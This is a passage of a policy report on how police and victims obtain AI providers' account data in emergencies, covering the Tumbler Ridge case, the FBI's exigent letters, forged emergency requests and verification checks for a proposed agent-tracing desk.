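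OpenAI requires officials to submit requests through an online portal. In an emergency, they must give a name and contact details, describe the danger, and specify the data and the period they want. They must also explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would avert the harm. For ordinary requests, OpenAI requires enough information to identify the account unambiguously. It does not list this requirement for emergencies, which could matter for agents because the police seldom know the account at the start.

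The policy also fills a gap in the Act by promising to notify users before disclosing their data. OpenAI may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency where notice could put someone in danger. Anthropic has a similar exception. Neither company sets a deadline for telling a user about an emergency disclosure, though OpenAI promises delayed notice once a legal prohibition, such as a court's secrecy order, ends.

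Where it can, Anthropic also encourages agencies to get data directly from the customer. That would work well with the retailer, which didn't know its agent was doing harm, but it would alert a criminal operator to the investigation.

If the police have time to get a warrant but worry that the logs will expire first, they can ask the company to preserve them. OpenAI will set a user's data aside for 90 days, and for another 90 if the police renew the request. This suits many agent incidents better than an emergency request, because it does not depend on danger to life. But only government agencies can use the procedure, so a victim has to persuade the police to act before the logs expire.

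The companies' own reports show how rarely AI providers receive emergency requests.

| July–December 2025 | Emergency requests | Of these, data disclosed | Other government requests for account data | Of these, data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, worldwide | 3,343 | 2,652 (79%) | 32,240 | 84% |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1 (10%) | 299 | 70% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 22 | 41% |

Apple's figures suggest that a company with a large, round-the-clock operation grants most emergency requests. Apple challenged or rejected 258 emergency requests, about 8%, and provided no data in response. It provided no data in another 433 cases for other reasons, such as having no matching data. In the United States alone, it received 1,143 emergency requests and disclosed data in 75% of them.

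OpenAI disclosed data for one request out of ten, but ten is too few to show that it is stricter than Apple, and OpenAI does not explain what happened to the other nine. The police may also want different things from the two companies. Apple can often tell them when and how a missing person's phone last connected to its services, which is more likely than a chat log to help find that person.

OpenAI reported one emergency request for the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026. Other government requests have grown too. Emergencies made up about 3% of the total in late 2025 and just under 4% in early 2026, so the police do not seem to be using them in place of warrants. None of these reports separates agents from ordinary chatbot use. They also count requests from the authorities, so they probably omit warnings that a company sends on its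 own initiative, which were at issue in the best-known AI case.

### Tumbler Ridge: the account OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over concerning behaviour but had not told the police.

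O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the system had flagged her conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police.

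After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. Nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released her name, and then gave it to them.

O'Leary's letter doesn't suggest that US law prevented a warning, and gives only OpenAI's own threshold as the reason. The Act's emergency exception does not require the danger to be imminent, so OpenAI's rule was stricter than the Act. Still, the shooting was eight months away, and it is debatable whether the messages showed an emergency that required disclosure "without delay". The exception for contents also does not clearly cover Canadian police, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body. OpenAI could have alerted a US agency, or given Canadian police only her account details,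 since the ban on disclosing records to governments does not extend to foreign ones.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria, which it began revising with mental health, behavioural and police experts some months before the letter. A referral no longer depends on the user having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would make a referral. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

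A lower threshold would probably have led OpenAI to report this account to the police, though they might not have been able to prevent the shooting. It will also lead OpenAI to report people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a very small error rate could expose the private conversations of thousands of people. OpenAI can only make these reports because an automated system checks conversations before anyone has complained. Tracing an agent after an attack does not require this kind of ongoing surveillance.

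Canadian ministers wanted more than the letter offered. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the police should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, he had also discussed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Canadian experts could help assess flagged conversations. Altman later apologised for the failure to alert the police.

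In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it. Companies would have to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police when a user poses a risk to others, a requirement that JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes as a direct response to the shooting. The regulator could then see a threshold like OpenAI's before a tragedy exposed it. But this provision would only require companies to explain their policies, so a company could presumably comply while keeping a high threshold. JURIST considers it uncertain whether existing Canadian law requires an AI company to report a dangerous user. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government in September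 to amend the Criminal Code as well.

The province has also tried to find out what ChatGPT and the shooter wrote to each other. Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history, as Weichel reported when the province sued the company in California (*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The emergency exception is of little use here because the danger had already passed. An investigation after the fact needs a court order, consent or some other legal basis.

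British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked the provincial supreme court to review the order.

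## The FBI's exigent letters: how an emergency procedure became routine

Emergency requests to AI companies are still rare, but the FBI's emergency requests to phone companies became routine in the 2000s. Employees of three US phone companies worked in an FBI office and could look up a number as soon as an agent asked. Agents made these requests with "exigent letters", form letters that cited urgent circumstances and promised a subpoena later. Some cases were not emergencies, and often no subpoena followed.

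The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, revealed the practice in its *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007). Its later report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), explained how the practice grew.

### What the FBI promised the phone companies

In an exigent letter, an agent asked a company for the records of a list of phone numbers "due to exigent circumstances". In nearly all the letters, the agent added that subpoenas were already with federal prosecutors, who would serve them as soon as possible. This was often false, and some of the agents who signed the letters knew it. When legal papers followed, they were usually national security letters, which let the FBI demand records in writing without a judge's approval.

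| | National security letter | Lawful emergency disclosure | Exigent letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Relevance to an authorised terrorism or espionage investigation | Danger of death or serious injury | Unspecified urgency |
| Must the company comply? | Yes | No | No, but the FBI tells it that a subpoena is coming |
| Approval inside the FBI | Three reviewers, then a senior official who signs | A senior field official or higher, from August 2005 | One signature, usually a supervisory agent's |
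| Explanation on file | Yes | Yes, from March 2007 at the latest | None required |

The FBI already had a separate form of letter for lawful emergency disclosures. Glenn Rogers, who ran the office where the phone company staff worked, knew the difference between the two. When investigators asked him whether exigent letters were for threats of death or serious injury, he said no, they were for "rapidly moving events" that needed immediate attention.

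### How the arrangement worked

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one phone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office. Prosecutors worked there too, so agents could quickly get a grand jury subpoena before asking for records. After the prosecutors moved out, an agent signed the first exigent letter in November 2002 as a placeholder for a subpoena. The New York office followed these early letters with the promised subpoenas.

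Staff who moved to Washington took the idea with them to the new Communications Analysis Unit, which analysed phone records for investigators across the FBI. By late 2004, employees of three companies worked there. The companies' names are classified, so the Inspector General calls them A, B and C. A typical request went through five steps:

1. An investigator elsewhere in the FBI asked the unit about a phone number.
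2. Someone in the unit passed the number to a company employee by letter, email, phone, word of mouth or post-it note.
3. The employee searched the company's database from a desk in the same room.
4. The unit loaded the records into an FBI database, normally without checking that they matched the request.
5. The unit asked the original investigator's office for a subpoena or national security letter to cover the records it already had.

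The last step was the weakest because the unit could neither open investigations nor issue national security letters, so it depended on other offices to keep its promises. Those offices already had their records and had little reason to do the paperwork. Some requests also weren't tied to an open investigation, so no valid letter could be issued for them.

The other steps became looser too. Company employees sometimes wrote the exigent letters themselves and gave them to agents to sign, in some cases after handing over the records. One analyst at Company A made a desktop icon that produced the letter. Agents made many requests without any letter. In 2006, a member of the unit told Company C's employee that a letter for each number was "not practical" because there were hundreds to check.

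In a "sneak peek", a company employee searched the database and described the results to an agent, or let the agent look at the screen, so that the agent could decide whether to request the records formally. Company C's employee estimated that he did this about 300 times, for nearly half of the requests he received. At Company A it happened daily. Two of the companies also went beyond looking up past calls by continuously monitoring "hot numbers" for the FBI and reporting when someone used them. The FBI requested this for at least 152 numbers, mainly to find fugitives, without a court order or other legal process.

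### How many requests, and how many emergencies

The unit issued 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, with the annual count rising from 70 in 2003 to 323 in 2004. Other FBI offices issued another 76. The true total is probably higher, since one New York agent thought he had signed at least 50 to 60 letters but investigators found only 19. The unit also requested records on more than 3,500 numbers without first providing a letter or any legal process.

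Nobody can say what share of these requests were emergencies, because the unit did not have to write down the reason. Its agents also disagreed about what an exigent circumstance was. Some thought it meant a threat to life, while others thought it was enough that a senior official wanted the information. The unit helped with bomb threats, kidnappings and terrorist plots, but it also used the letters to search for fugitives, investigate leaks to the press, and request records on phone numbers linked to a terrorist who was already dead.

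The best figures on legal process come from the FBI's own review, which ended in 2009. It covered 4,379 phone numbers from the exigent letters and from later attempts to legalise the requests.

| What the FBI found | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A valid subpoena or national security letter | 1,405 | 32% |
| None, but a relevant investigation was still open, so the FBI issued a new letter | 1,800 | 41% |
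| Neither, but an emergency could have justified disclosure | 147 | 3% |
| No basis for keeping the records, so the FBI deleted them | 739 | 17% |
| No records in FBI databases | 288 | 7% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because, in the partial data the FBI supplied, about 85% of these subpoenas and letters were dated after the request. The 3% in the third row understates the share of emergencies because, as the FBI objected, its reviewers considered an emergency only when they had found no other reason to keep the records. They found an emergency for 17% of the 886 numbers they checked for one.

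### The reporters' phone records

The unit's work on press leaks shows how much one careless request could expose. An agent investigating a leak asked whether the companies could retrieve records of certain calls involving reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. He wanted to know whether the records existed before seeking permission to subpoena them. Justice Department rules required the Attorney General to approve such subpoenas because they could threaten press freedom.

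A supervisor in the unit requested the records with an exigent letter. The agent had not asked him to, and later told investigators that there was no urgency. The letter did not specify a date range, so Company A supplied records of 1,627 calls, going back 22 months for some numbers. Only three of the calls fell within the seven months the agent was interested in. The FBI kept all the records in a searchable database for more than three years and never obtained a subpoena. The prosecutor on the case learned about the records from the Inspector General's staff in 2008, and the FBI then deleted them and notified the newspapers.

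In another leak case, an agent gave Company A's analyst a reporter's mobile number to help him search a different person's records. The analyst also searched the reporter's calls on his own initiative, and a supervisor in the unit prompted the other two companies to do the same. This case is harder to blame on one supervisor's mistake than the first reporter case, because employees of all three companies searched a journalist's records without legal process.

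### Why it grew

Each request took an agent little effort. A national security letter required a written justification and approval from four people, but an agent could get a sneak peek by taking a short walk. The FBI paid the companies under contract, and Company C charged a flat monthly rate for watching up to 1,000 hot numbers, so adding another within that limit cost nothing extra. The arrangement also spared FBI staff from retyping phone records, which had often arrived on paper before the contracts.

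The companies' employees were poorly placed to object. They had FBI email accounts, attended the unit's meetings and went to its happy hours, and one began his emails with "Team". Another told investigators that "it wasn't my place to police the police". Company B's employee usually knew nothing about the case behind a request. He refused the first exigent letter he saw, in September 2004, but his supervisor told him to accept it and make sure the legal papers followed.

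Each side also assumed that the other's lawyers had approved the letters. Three agents took their concerns to Rogers, and two recalled him saying that lawyers had cleared the practice. Rogers did not remember these conversations. He had relied on the word of a Company A analyst and had never asked an FBI lawyer. An FBI lawyer who learned of the letters in December 2004 tried to limit them to emergencies and speed up the paperwork, but she did not stop them. In 2006 she rewrote the form to promise a national security letter instead of a subpoena.

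The promise had no deadline, and the FBI faced no consequences for breaking it. In January 2005, Companies B and C listed 188 numbers for which they still needed legal papers, about two-thirds of those the unit had asked them about in 2004. The unit built a database to track the papers it still had to provide, but its staff found it cumbersome and a new unit chief let them stop using it. Over the following eight months, the unit obtained papers for only about a quarter of Company B's outstanding requests.

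In 2006, officials tried to clear the backlog with 11 "blanket" national security letters, one of which covered 700 numbers. The law does not let officials issue such letters retroactively, and some of the numbers had nothing to do with national security. Prosecutors later declined to charge anyone over the exigent letters.

Finally, nobody outside the arrangement could see how often the FBI used it. The FBI reports its national security letters to Congress, but it did not count exigent letters, and the unit did not have to keep copies. The annual report on emergency disclosures would not have included them because it left out phone records until 2015. The Inspector General had to subpoena the phone companies to find the letters.

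### What the FBI changed, and the dispute over voluntary disclosure

In March 2007, the FBI banned letters that promised legal process later. It kept national security letters, which it called indispensable in its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007). It also began requiring a senior official's approval and a written record of the emergency for emergency requests. By January 2008, the phone companies' employees had moved out of the FBI's offices. FBI officials said the companies could still respond quickly in an emergency, which suggests that sharing an office had not been essential for speed.

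The FBI also argued afterward that the emergency exception could justify exigent letters. The Inspector General rejected this, partly because some cases were not emergencies and the officials involved had not relied on the exception at the time. In July 2006, after an interview with investigators, the FBI lawyer who had advised the unit emailed a superior that the disclosures arguably fit the exception. She wrote that the FBI had never tried to use it that way, but "maybe we should, and that would solve the problem". The exception also depends on the company believing there is an emergency, and the employees who handed over the records seldom knew enough to form that belief.

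Inspector General Fine told Congress in 2010 that the FBI had circumvented the law. At the same hearing, the chairman of the Subcommittee on the Constitution, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties called the findings "disturbing".

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the government, addressed sneak peeks in 2008. It concluded that a company may not even tell the FBI whether it serves a particular phone number unless an exception applies. But in January 2010 it accepted an FBI argument that, in some circumstances, companies could volunteer certain call records without legal process or an emergency. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the department could keep the 2010 opinion secret.

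### What a permanent desk for AI incidents would need

A permanent desk linking AI companies to an incident-response agency, such as CISA in the United States, would spare a victim like Hugging Face from contacting every company itself. But the desk would also make each request easy to make, as the FBI's arrangement did, and its staff would soon know each other well. The companies should therefore keep the employees who handle requests in their own offices, answering to their own lawyers.

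The agency should have to record the incident, the evidence to search for, the period to search, the legal basis and the name of the official who approved the request. The desk's software could block a request until these fields are complete. Filling them in would take minutes, a small delay when the aim is to trace an agent within hours. The provider should separately log what it searched and disclosed. An auditor could then compare the two logs to find requests that one side had failed to record.

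The log should also include informal answers and searches that find nothing. A provider that tells the agency "one of our customers matches" has arguably disclosed something about that customer, by the reasoning the Office of Legal Counsel applied to phone numbers. If suspending the account is enough, the provider need only tell the desk that it has dealt with the complaint.

If the agency promises to send paperwork later, the promise needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it. For example, the desk could stop accepting non-urgent requests from any office with overdue papers, and the agency could lock the data it had received until the papers arrived. Company B's employee kept a careful spreadsheet of the paperwork the FBI owed him, but he could only send reminders.

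The count should go every month to an independent body, such as an inspector general, with yearly totals for the legislature and the public. It should cover accounts searched and identities disclosed as well as requests, because a single request can name hundreds of people. The FBI's director and its top lawyer both said they did not know how the unit was using exigent letters until the Inspector General's first investigation in 2006. A monthly count would have shown the problem in 2004, when the number of letters more than quadrupled.

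## Forged emergency requests: when the person asking is not the police

The phone company employees in the FBI's office at least knew who was asking them for records, but most providers receive requests from strangers. Since at least 2021, criminals have exploited this by sending emergency requests in the name of real police forces. US law protects a provider that honestly believes a forged request, so a user's safety depends largely on how well the provider checks the sender.

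### Why urgency defeats verification

Emergency requests come without a warrant or subpoena, so staff have little to judge them by except the sender's email address and description of the danger. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police agencies, according to the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2022). Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told the site that no validated list exists of the people entitled to make these requests. He added that such a list would change constantly, and that the system would still be only as secure as the least secure officer's email account.

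A genuine police email address is weak evidence that the police sent the request. Criminals have taken over official mailboxes, mostly through phishing and passwords stolen by malware, and sent requests from them. In early 2022, the messaging platform Discord received one of these requests, confirmed that it came from a real police account, and handed over the data. It learned only later that someone had hijacked the account.

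Staff also face pressure to say yes because somebody may die if they refuse a real request, while granting a forged one harms a user who may never hear of it. Large companies make this choice many times a day. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, about 200 a day, as Krebs on Security (2024) reported. It provided records for about 90% of all police demands it received in that period.

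### What forgers obtained, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Apple and Meta gave out customers' street addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses in response to forged emergency requests (Miller-Osborn, 2026, *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access*). An investigator tracing an agent would ask for the same kinds of records. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Bloomberg reported in 2022 that forgers had also deceived Google and Twitter, and that criminals had used such data to break into accounts and to extort women and minors, sometimes for sexual material. Engadget's *Hackers are reportedly using emergency data requests to extort women and minors* noted that the number of forged requests was unclear because they appeared to come from real agencies.

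Federal prosecutors charged two men in March 2023 over a break-in at a Drug Enforcement Administration portal, which Krebs on Security described as a gateway to 16 federal databases. One of them had logged in on 7 May 2022 with a police officer's stolen password, according to The Star's *Man hacks law enforcement database to extort victim and threaten family* (2024). He then sent a victim their social security number and home address, and threatened to harm their family unless they gave up their Instagram accounts. An investigator said the men had also faked life-threatening situations to get personal data, although the break-in itself did not involve a forged request. A judge sentenced them to 25 and 27 months in prison in mid-2025, about three years after the login, as the US Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft* reports.

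In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned companies that advertisements for hijacked accounts were increasing, including one from a seller who claimed to control government email in more than 25 countries. It also described a forged request that PayPal refused, which was presented as a request under a legal assistance treaty and included a case number and a story about child trafficking. In 2021, a British teenager had charged $100 to $250 per forged request. By 2024, one seller wanted $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful one. The higher price may mean that forgery had become harder, but two sellers are weak evidence, and a determined stalker could afford either price.

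The best-documented cases since then involve attacks on the systems meant to stop forgeries. In September 2025, Google found that criminals had created a fake account in its portal for police requests. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) describes the portal and the group that claimed responsibility. Google disabled the fake account and said nobody had used it to request or view data, according to *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (ThaiCERT, 2025).

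Two weeks later, someone sent a forged legal order to the registrar for the web address of Kodex, a company that vets police requests for technology firms. Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025) explains that the registrar froze the address, which took Kodex's portal offline for nearly four hours. No customer data leaked. In February 2026, Miller-Osborn's company found a seller offering US police mailboxes for $1,000 each and a Kodex police account for $2,000. The advertisement does not prove that the account worked. There is no reliable total for victims or money lost.

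### Four checks and the time they take

Four kinds of check could stop many of these forgeries. The times below are rough estimates because the companies that use these checks do not appear to have published measurements.

| Check | Time added during an emergency | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to an independently found number | Minutes, or hours if the station is closed | A hijacked mailbox | A dishonest officer |
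| Verified request portal | Almost none for an officer with an account; longer for a first-time user | Requests from unknown senders | A stolen portal login |
| Digital signature | Seconds | Altered or invented documents | A stolen signing key |
| Second approver in the police force | Minutes, if someone is on duty | One hijacked account | A takeover of the force's whole email system |

A call-back works only if the provider looks up the phone number itself. The FBI suggests that a suspicious company contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent, but writing to the sender is useless if a criminal is reading the mailbox. Miller-Osborn recommends calling the police force's publicly listed number for every emergency request. Android Authority reported that in 2022 Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also called for call-backs, along with dedicated portals.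 It is unclear how many providers now make these calls. Even a 20-minute delay could matter in a kidnapping, but it is usually acceptable in an agent incident with a deadline of hours.

Portals are the most widely adopted safeguard. Google and OpenAI run their own, and about 60 companies were handling all their police requests through Kodex by late 2024. Kodex scores officials on their record of valid requests, so a newcomer with an urgent demand gets more scrutiny. It had enrolled more than 100,000 police users by March 2026, according to Kodex's *100,000 Strong*.

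Kodex also supplied the best available figure on what a second check achieves. In the 12 months to late 2024, 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed (30%) failed further verification, a far higher share than Apple challenged or rejected. Kodex has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells the check, and requests can presumably fail for innocent reasons, such as an officer not replying. The figure also leaves out forgeries that passed. Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 police users in the same period, 460 of them from US agencies.

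A successful portal becomes a target. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reports that criminals were discussing compromised Kodex accounts. A portal can also become a single point of failure. If the four-hour outage had coincided with an agent attack, it could have used up most of the time available for attribution. Providers need a fallback other than trusting email again, such as a phone list.

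Digital signatures are the fastest check because software can confirm who signed a document and whether anyone has changed it since. US law already requires them on some subpoenas from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA can issue subpoenas to find out who owns a vulnerable industrial system on the internet. Under section 659 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, such a subpoena has no force without a valid signature, so a provider can safely ignore it. The same rule covers the agency's electronic subpoenas about cyber incidents.

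CISA's power to identify system owners is also a useful model for tracing agents because Congress kept it narrow. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the agency can demand only a name, an address, the length and type of service, and a phone number or similar identifier such as a network address. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 systems. CISA must notify owners within seven days of identifying them and must generally destroy personal data within six months. In 2022 it issued 122 of these subpoenas and identified 162 owners or operators, according to its *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023). Although the subpoenas were signed, 21 were still unanswered at the end of the year.

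One agency can manage a few signing keys much more easily than 18,000 police bodies can. A 2021 Senate bill, the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, aimed to stop forged court orders by requiring digital signatures on orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders*, 2021). Courts would have had a free signing service and four years to adopt it once the technical standards were ready. Companies would have had immunity for refusing unsigned orders, according to the office's summary of the bill, *The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act* (2021).

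ProPublica's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill had taken effect, it might have helped the registrar reject the order against Kodex, provided that the order claimed to come from a US court. It would not have covered emergency requests, which by definition come without a court order.

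A second approver helps most when that person works for the police force and confirms the request from a separate device. An internal approval rule like the FBI's protects a provider only if the provider can see that somebody followed it. A second reviewer at the provider may catch a hasty decision, but would see the same convincing paperwork as the first.

### Enrolling requesters before an incident

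A desk for tracing AI agents would have a harder job than a police portal because companies and foreign authorities would also use it, and companies are easy to impersonate. In April 2026, an attacker posing as a senior contributor to the cryptocurrency platform CoW Swap sent false identity documents to Finland's domain registry. The registry transferred the platform's web address, and the attacker used it for phishing (Domain Name Wire, 2026). A tracing desk that accepted the same documents might give an attacker a customer's name.

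It might also suspend the wrong account. A rival of the bicycle-parts retailer could get the retailer's price-checking agent shut down by inventing an attack, without needing to learn anybody's identity. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, warns that forgers also use small requests to build trust. They may ask a company to freeze an account, then return weeks later to ask for the money in it.

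AI makes forgery easier. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) lists AI among the factors expanding cybercrime. In a 2024 notice, the FBI advised reviewers to look for doctored logos and for legal citations that don't fit the sender's country. A language model can get the citations right and write hundreds of distinct requests. AI companies still receive so few emergency requests that a few hundred forgeries in one night could hide a real one. Writing quality is no longer a very useful test, and providers need to rely on credentials that a model cannot generate.

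Issuing those credentials takes time, but nearly all of that work can happen before an incident.

| Requester | What the desk can verify in advance | What remains for the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Police force | Legal powers, a staffed phone number, named officers and their signing keys | Whether the facts meet the legal test |
| Foreign authority | The same, with one national contact point vouching for each office | Whether the provider may disclose data to that country |
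| Large company or web host | Legal identity, the domains and addresses it controls, emergency contacts | Whether the evidence fits an attack on those systems |
| Small business | Usually nothing, since few will enrol | Whether its web host or a national response team will vouch for it |

Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at Berkeley, doubted that even the FBI could check in real time whether a request came from a small police department. Enrolment would make a real-time check unnecessary, because the national contact point could take a week beforehand to confirm that an office exists and check who works there and which number to call. Because staff change, credentials should expire after a few months unless the office renews them, and the office should be able to cancel any of them immediately.

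Each key should be stored on a physical device, so that a stolen password is not enough to sign a request. Companies should also keep their keys and emergency contacts outside their ordinary network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained several of its credentials, and a more malicious intruder could use a victim's email to misdirect the investigation.

Once enrolment is in place, the provider can run most of the remaining checks while it works on the complaint. Suppose the bicycle shop's web host is enrolled and sends a signed complaint at 3 a.m. The provider's software confirms the signature within seconds, and staff preserve the relevant logs and start searching. A forged complaint would waste some staff time at this stage but expose nobody, because no information has left the company. During the search, a colleague calls the host's registered number, and an automatic notice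 goes to a second contact there, who can raise the alarm if nobody at the host sent the complaint. By the time the search finds the retailer's account, the provider should know whether the complaint is genuine. If it is, the provider can suspend the account without naming the retailer to anyone.

If someone needs the name as well, the provider can require a second approver and a legal basis, which will rarely cause a harmful delay once the agent has stopped. The exception is a threat to someone's life, when the provider may have to disclose the name within minutes, but even then a signed request from an enrolled officer is much better evidence of who is asking than an email. Requests from outside the system can go into a separate queue with a mandatory call-back, so that a flood of forgeries would not delay enrolled requesters.

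Enrolment confirms a requester's identity but not their reasons for asking. In May 2026, a court sentenced a former police contact-point worker who pleaded guilty to unlawfully obtaining communications data, according to Leicestershire Police's *Former police staff member sentenced for unlawfully obtaining communications data* (2026). A credential check does little to stop an insider like him, so someone independent also has to examine the reasons for a request.

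## Emergency orders that a judge reviews afterwards

A judge can examine the reasons for a request without slowing the response if the review comes after the official has acted. Several surveillance laws require this later review, but voluntary emergency disclosure rules do not. Under these surveillance laws, an official who has no time to go to court can authorise the measure at once, then has a fixed period, usually two to seven days, to seek a judge's approval. If the judge refuses, the measure ends, and the law restricts what the government may do with anything it has gathered.

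Most of these laws govern live surveillance, such as listening to calls, rather than lookups of stored records. But they have been used for decades, so they offer some evidence on whether after-the-fact review restrains officials.

| | US emergency wiretap | US emergency tracing | US emergency intelligence surveillance | UK urgent interception warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy that threatens national security or is typical of organised crime | Similar dangers, or an ongoing attack on a protected computer | No time to get an order for foreign intelligence surveillance | An "urgent need" |
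| Who authorises it | An officer designated by a senior Justice Department official or a chief local prosecutor | The same | The Attorney General | A government minister |
| Deadline | Application within 48 hours | Court order within 48 hours | Application within seven days, with a judge told at the outset | Judge's decision by the third working day |
| If the judge refuses | The contents count as illegally obtained, and the person named receives notice | Tracing stops | No use in official proceedings, and tight limits on other use of information about Americans | The judge may order destruction or restrict use |

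### Emergency wiretaps

Section 2518 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, normally requires a judge's order before a wiretap begins. The judge must find probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed offence. The judge must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed, or look too dangerous or unlikely to succeed. In an emergency, subsection (7) lets a designated officer start the wiretap and apply for the order afterwards, but only if grounds for an order already exist.

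The section dates from 1968, and Congress added danger to life as a trigger in 1984. Computer attacks are still not a trigger, but if an agent attacked a hospital's systems, the danger to patients could justify an emergency wiretap. The conspiracy triggers fit agents less well, because a conspiracy normally requires at least two people and one operator can run thousands of agents alone.

Even where the power applies, it does little to help police identify an unknown operator. The application must normally describe the particular line or facility to tap, and police who are still looking for an agent's account can't do that. A wiretap becomes useful once they have the account and want to know what the operator will do next. They would probably need the provider's help, because traffic between a harness and a model is normally encrypted. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 525 wiretaps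 that encountered encryption, and in 486 of them officials could not read the messages.

If the judge refuses the application, or the officer ends the wiretap without getting an order, the law treats the contents as illegally obtained, even if the officer honestly believed there was an emergency. Within 90 days of a refused application, the judge must have notice served on the people it names, although the government can ask to postpone this for good cause.

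This protection has a gap that matters for AI. A defendant can ask a court to exclude an illegally intercepted phone call or spoken conversation, but the statute offers no such remedy for electronic communications, which would almost certainly include text typed to a model. To exclude those, the defendant would have to show that the interception also violated the Constitution. Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019) cite this gap, among others, in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* when they warn against treating wiretap law as the gold standard for privacy.

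### Tracing an attack while it is under way

A "pen register" records the numbers or addresses that a device contacts, and a "trap and trace device" records those that contact it. Neither records the content of the communications. According to a U.S. Department of Justice manual, the law on these devices also covers computer networks.

Section 3125 of the U.S. Code, *Emergency pen register and trap and trace device installation*, is the only one of the three US powers with a trigger written for computer attacks. Since 2002 it has covered "an ongoing attack on a protected computer" if the attack is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. "Protected computer" includes almost any machine connected to the internet, so the bicycle shop's server would count. The retailer's accidental flood was probably not a crime, but the officer only has to make a reasonable judgement. At 3 a.m. the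 flood would look much like a deliberate attack.

The shop already has the addresses that reached its server, so the police would learn more by tracing one step further back. They could have the company that rents out the attacking computer record every address that the computer contacts. Alongside thousands of connections to the shop, the record might show a few to an AI provider. The police would then know which provider to ask and exactly when the connections occurred, which Hugging Face did not know for a week. The times would help the provider find the right session in its logs.

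But tracing captures only traffic sent after the trace begins, so it could not have helped Hugging Face after 13 July. It can also fail to identify the model's provider. If a harness repeats failed requests without consulting the model, hours may pass before it contacts the provider again. If the operator reaches the model through a cloud company, the trace may lead only to that company.

Section 3125 also does not give the police the operator's name or access to prompts and past logs. They need legal process or one of the exceptions to the ban on disclosure to get those, and the emergency exception requires danger to life or body. Congress added computer attacks to the tracing power but not to that exception. The police could therefore learn within an hour which company hosts an attacking agent's model, then wait days for a subpoena to learn who operates the agent.

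The deadline for tracing is stricter than the one for wiretaps. Under the U.S. Code, a court must have issued an order within 48 hours, and a pending application is not enough. But the review is much weaker. A government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and the judge does not have to ask whether there was an emergency. Section 3125 also has no rule on destroying the records if the judge refuses the order, or on telling the person whose contacts the police recorded.

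### Intelligence surveillance: from 24 hours to seven days

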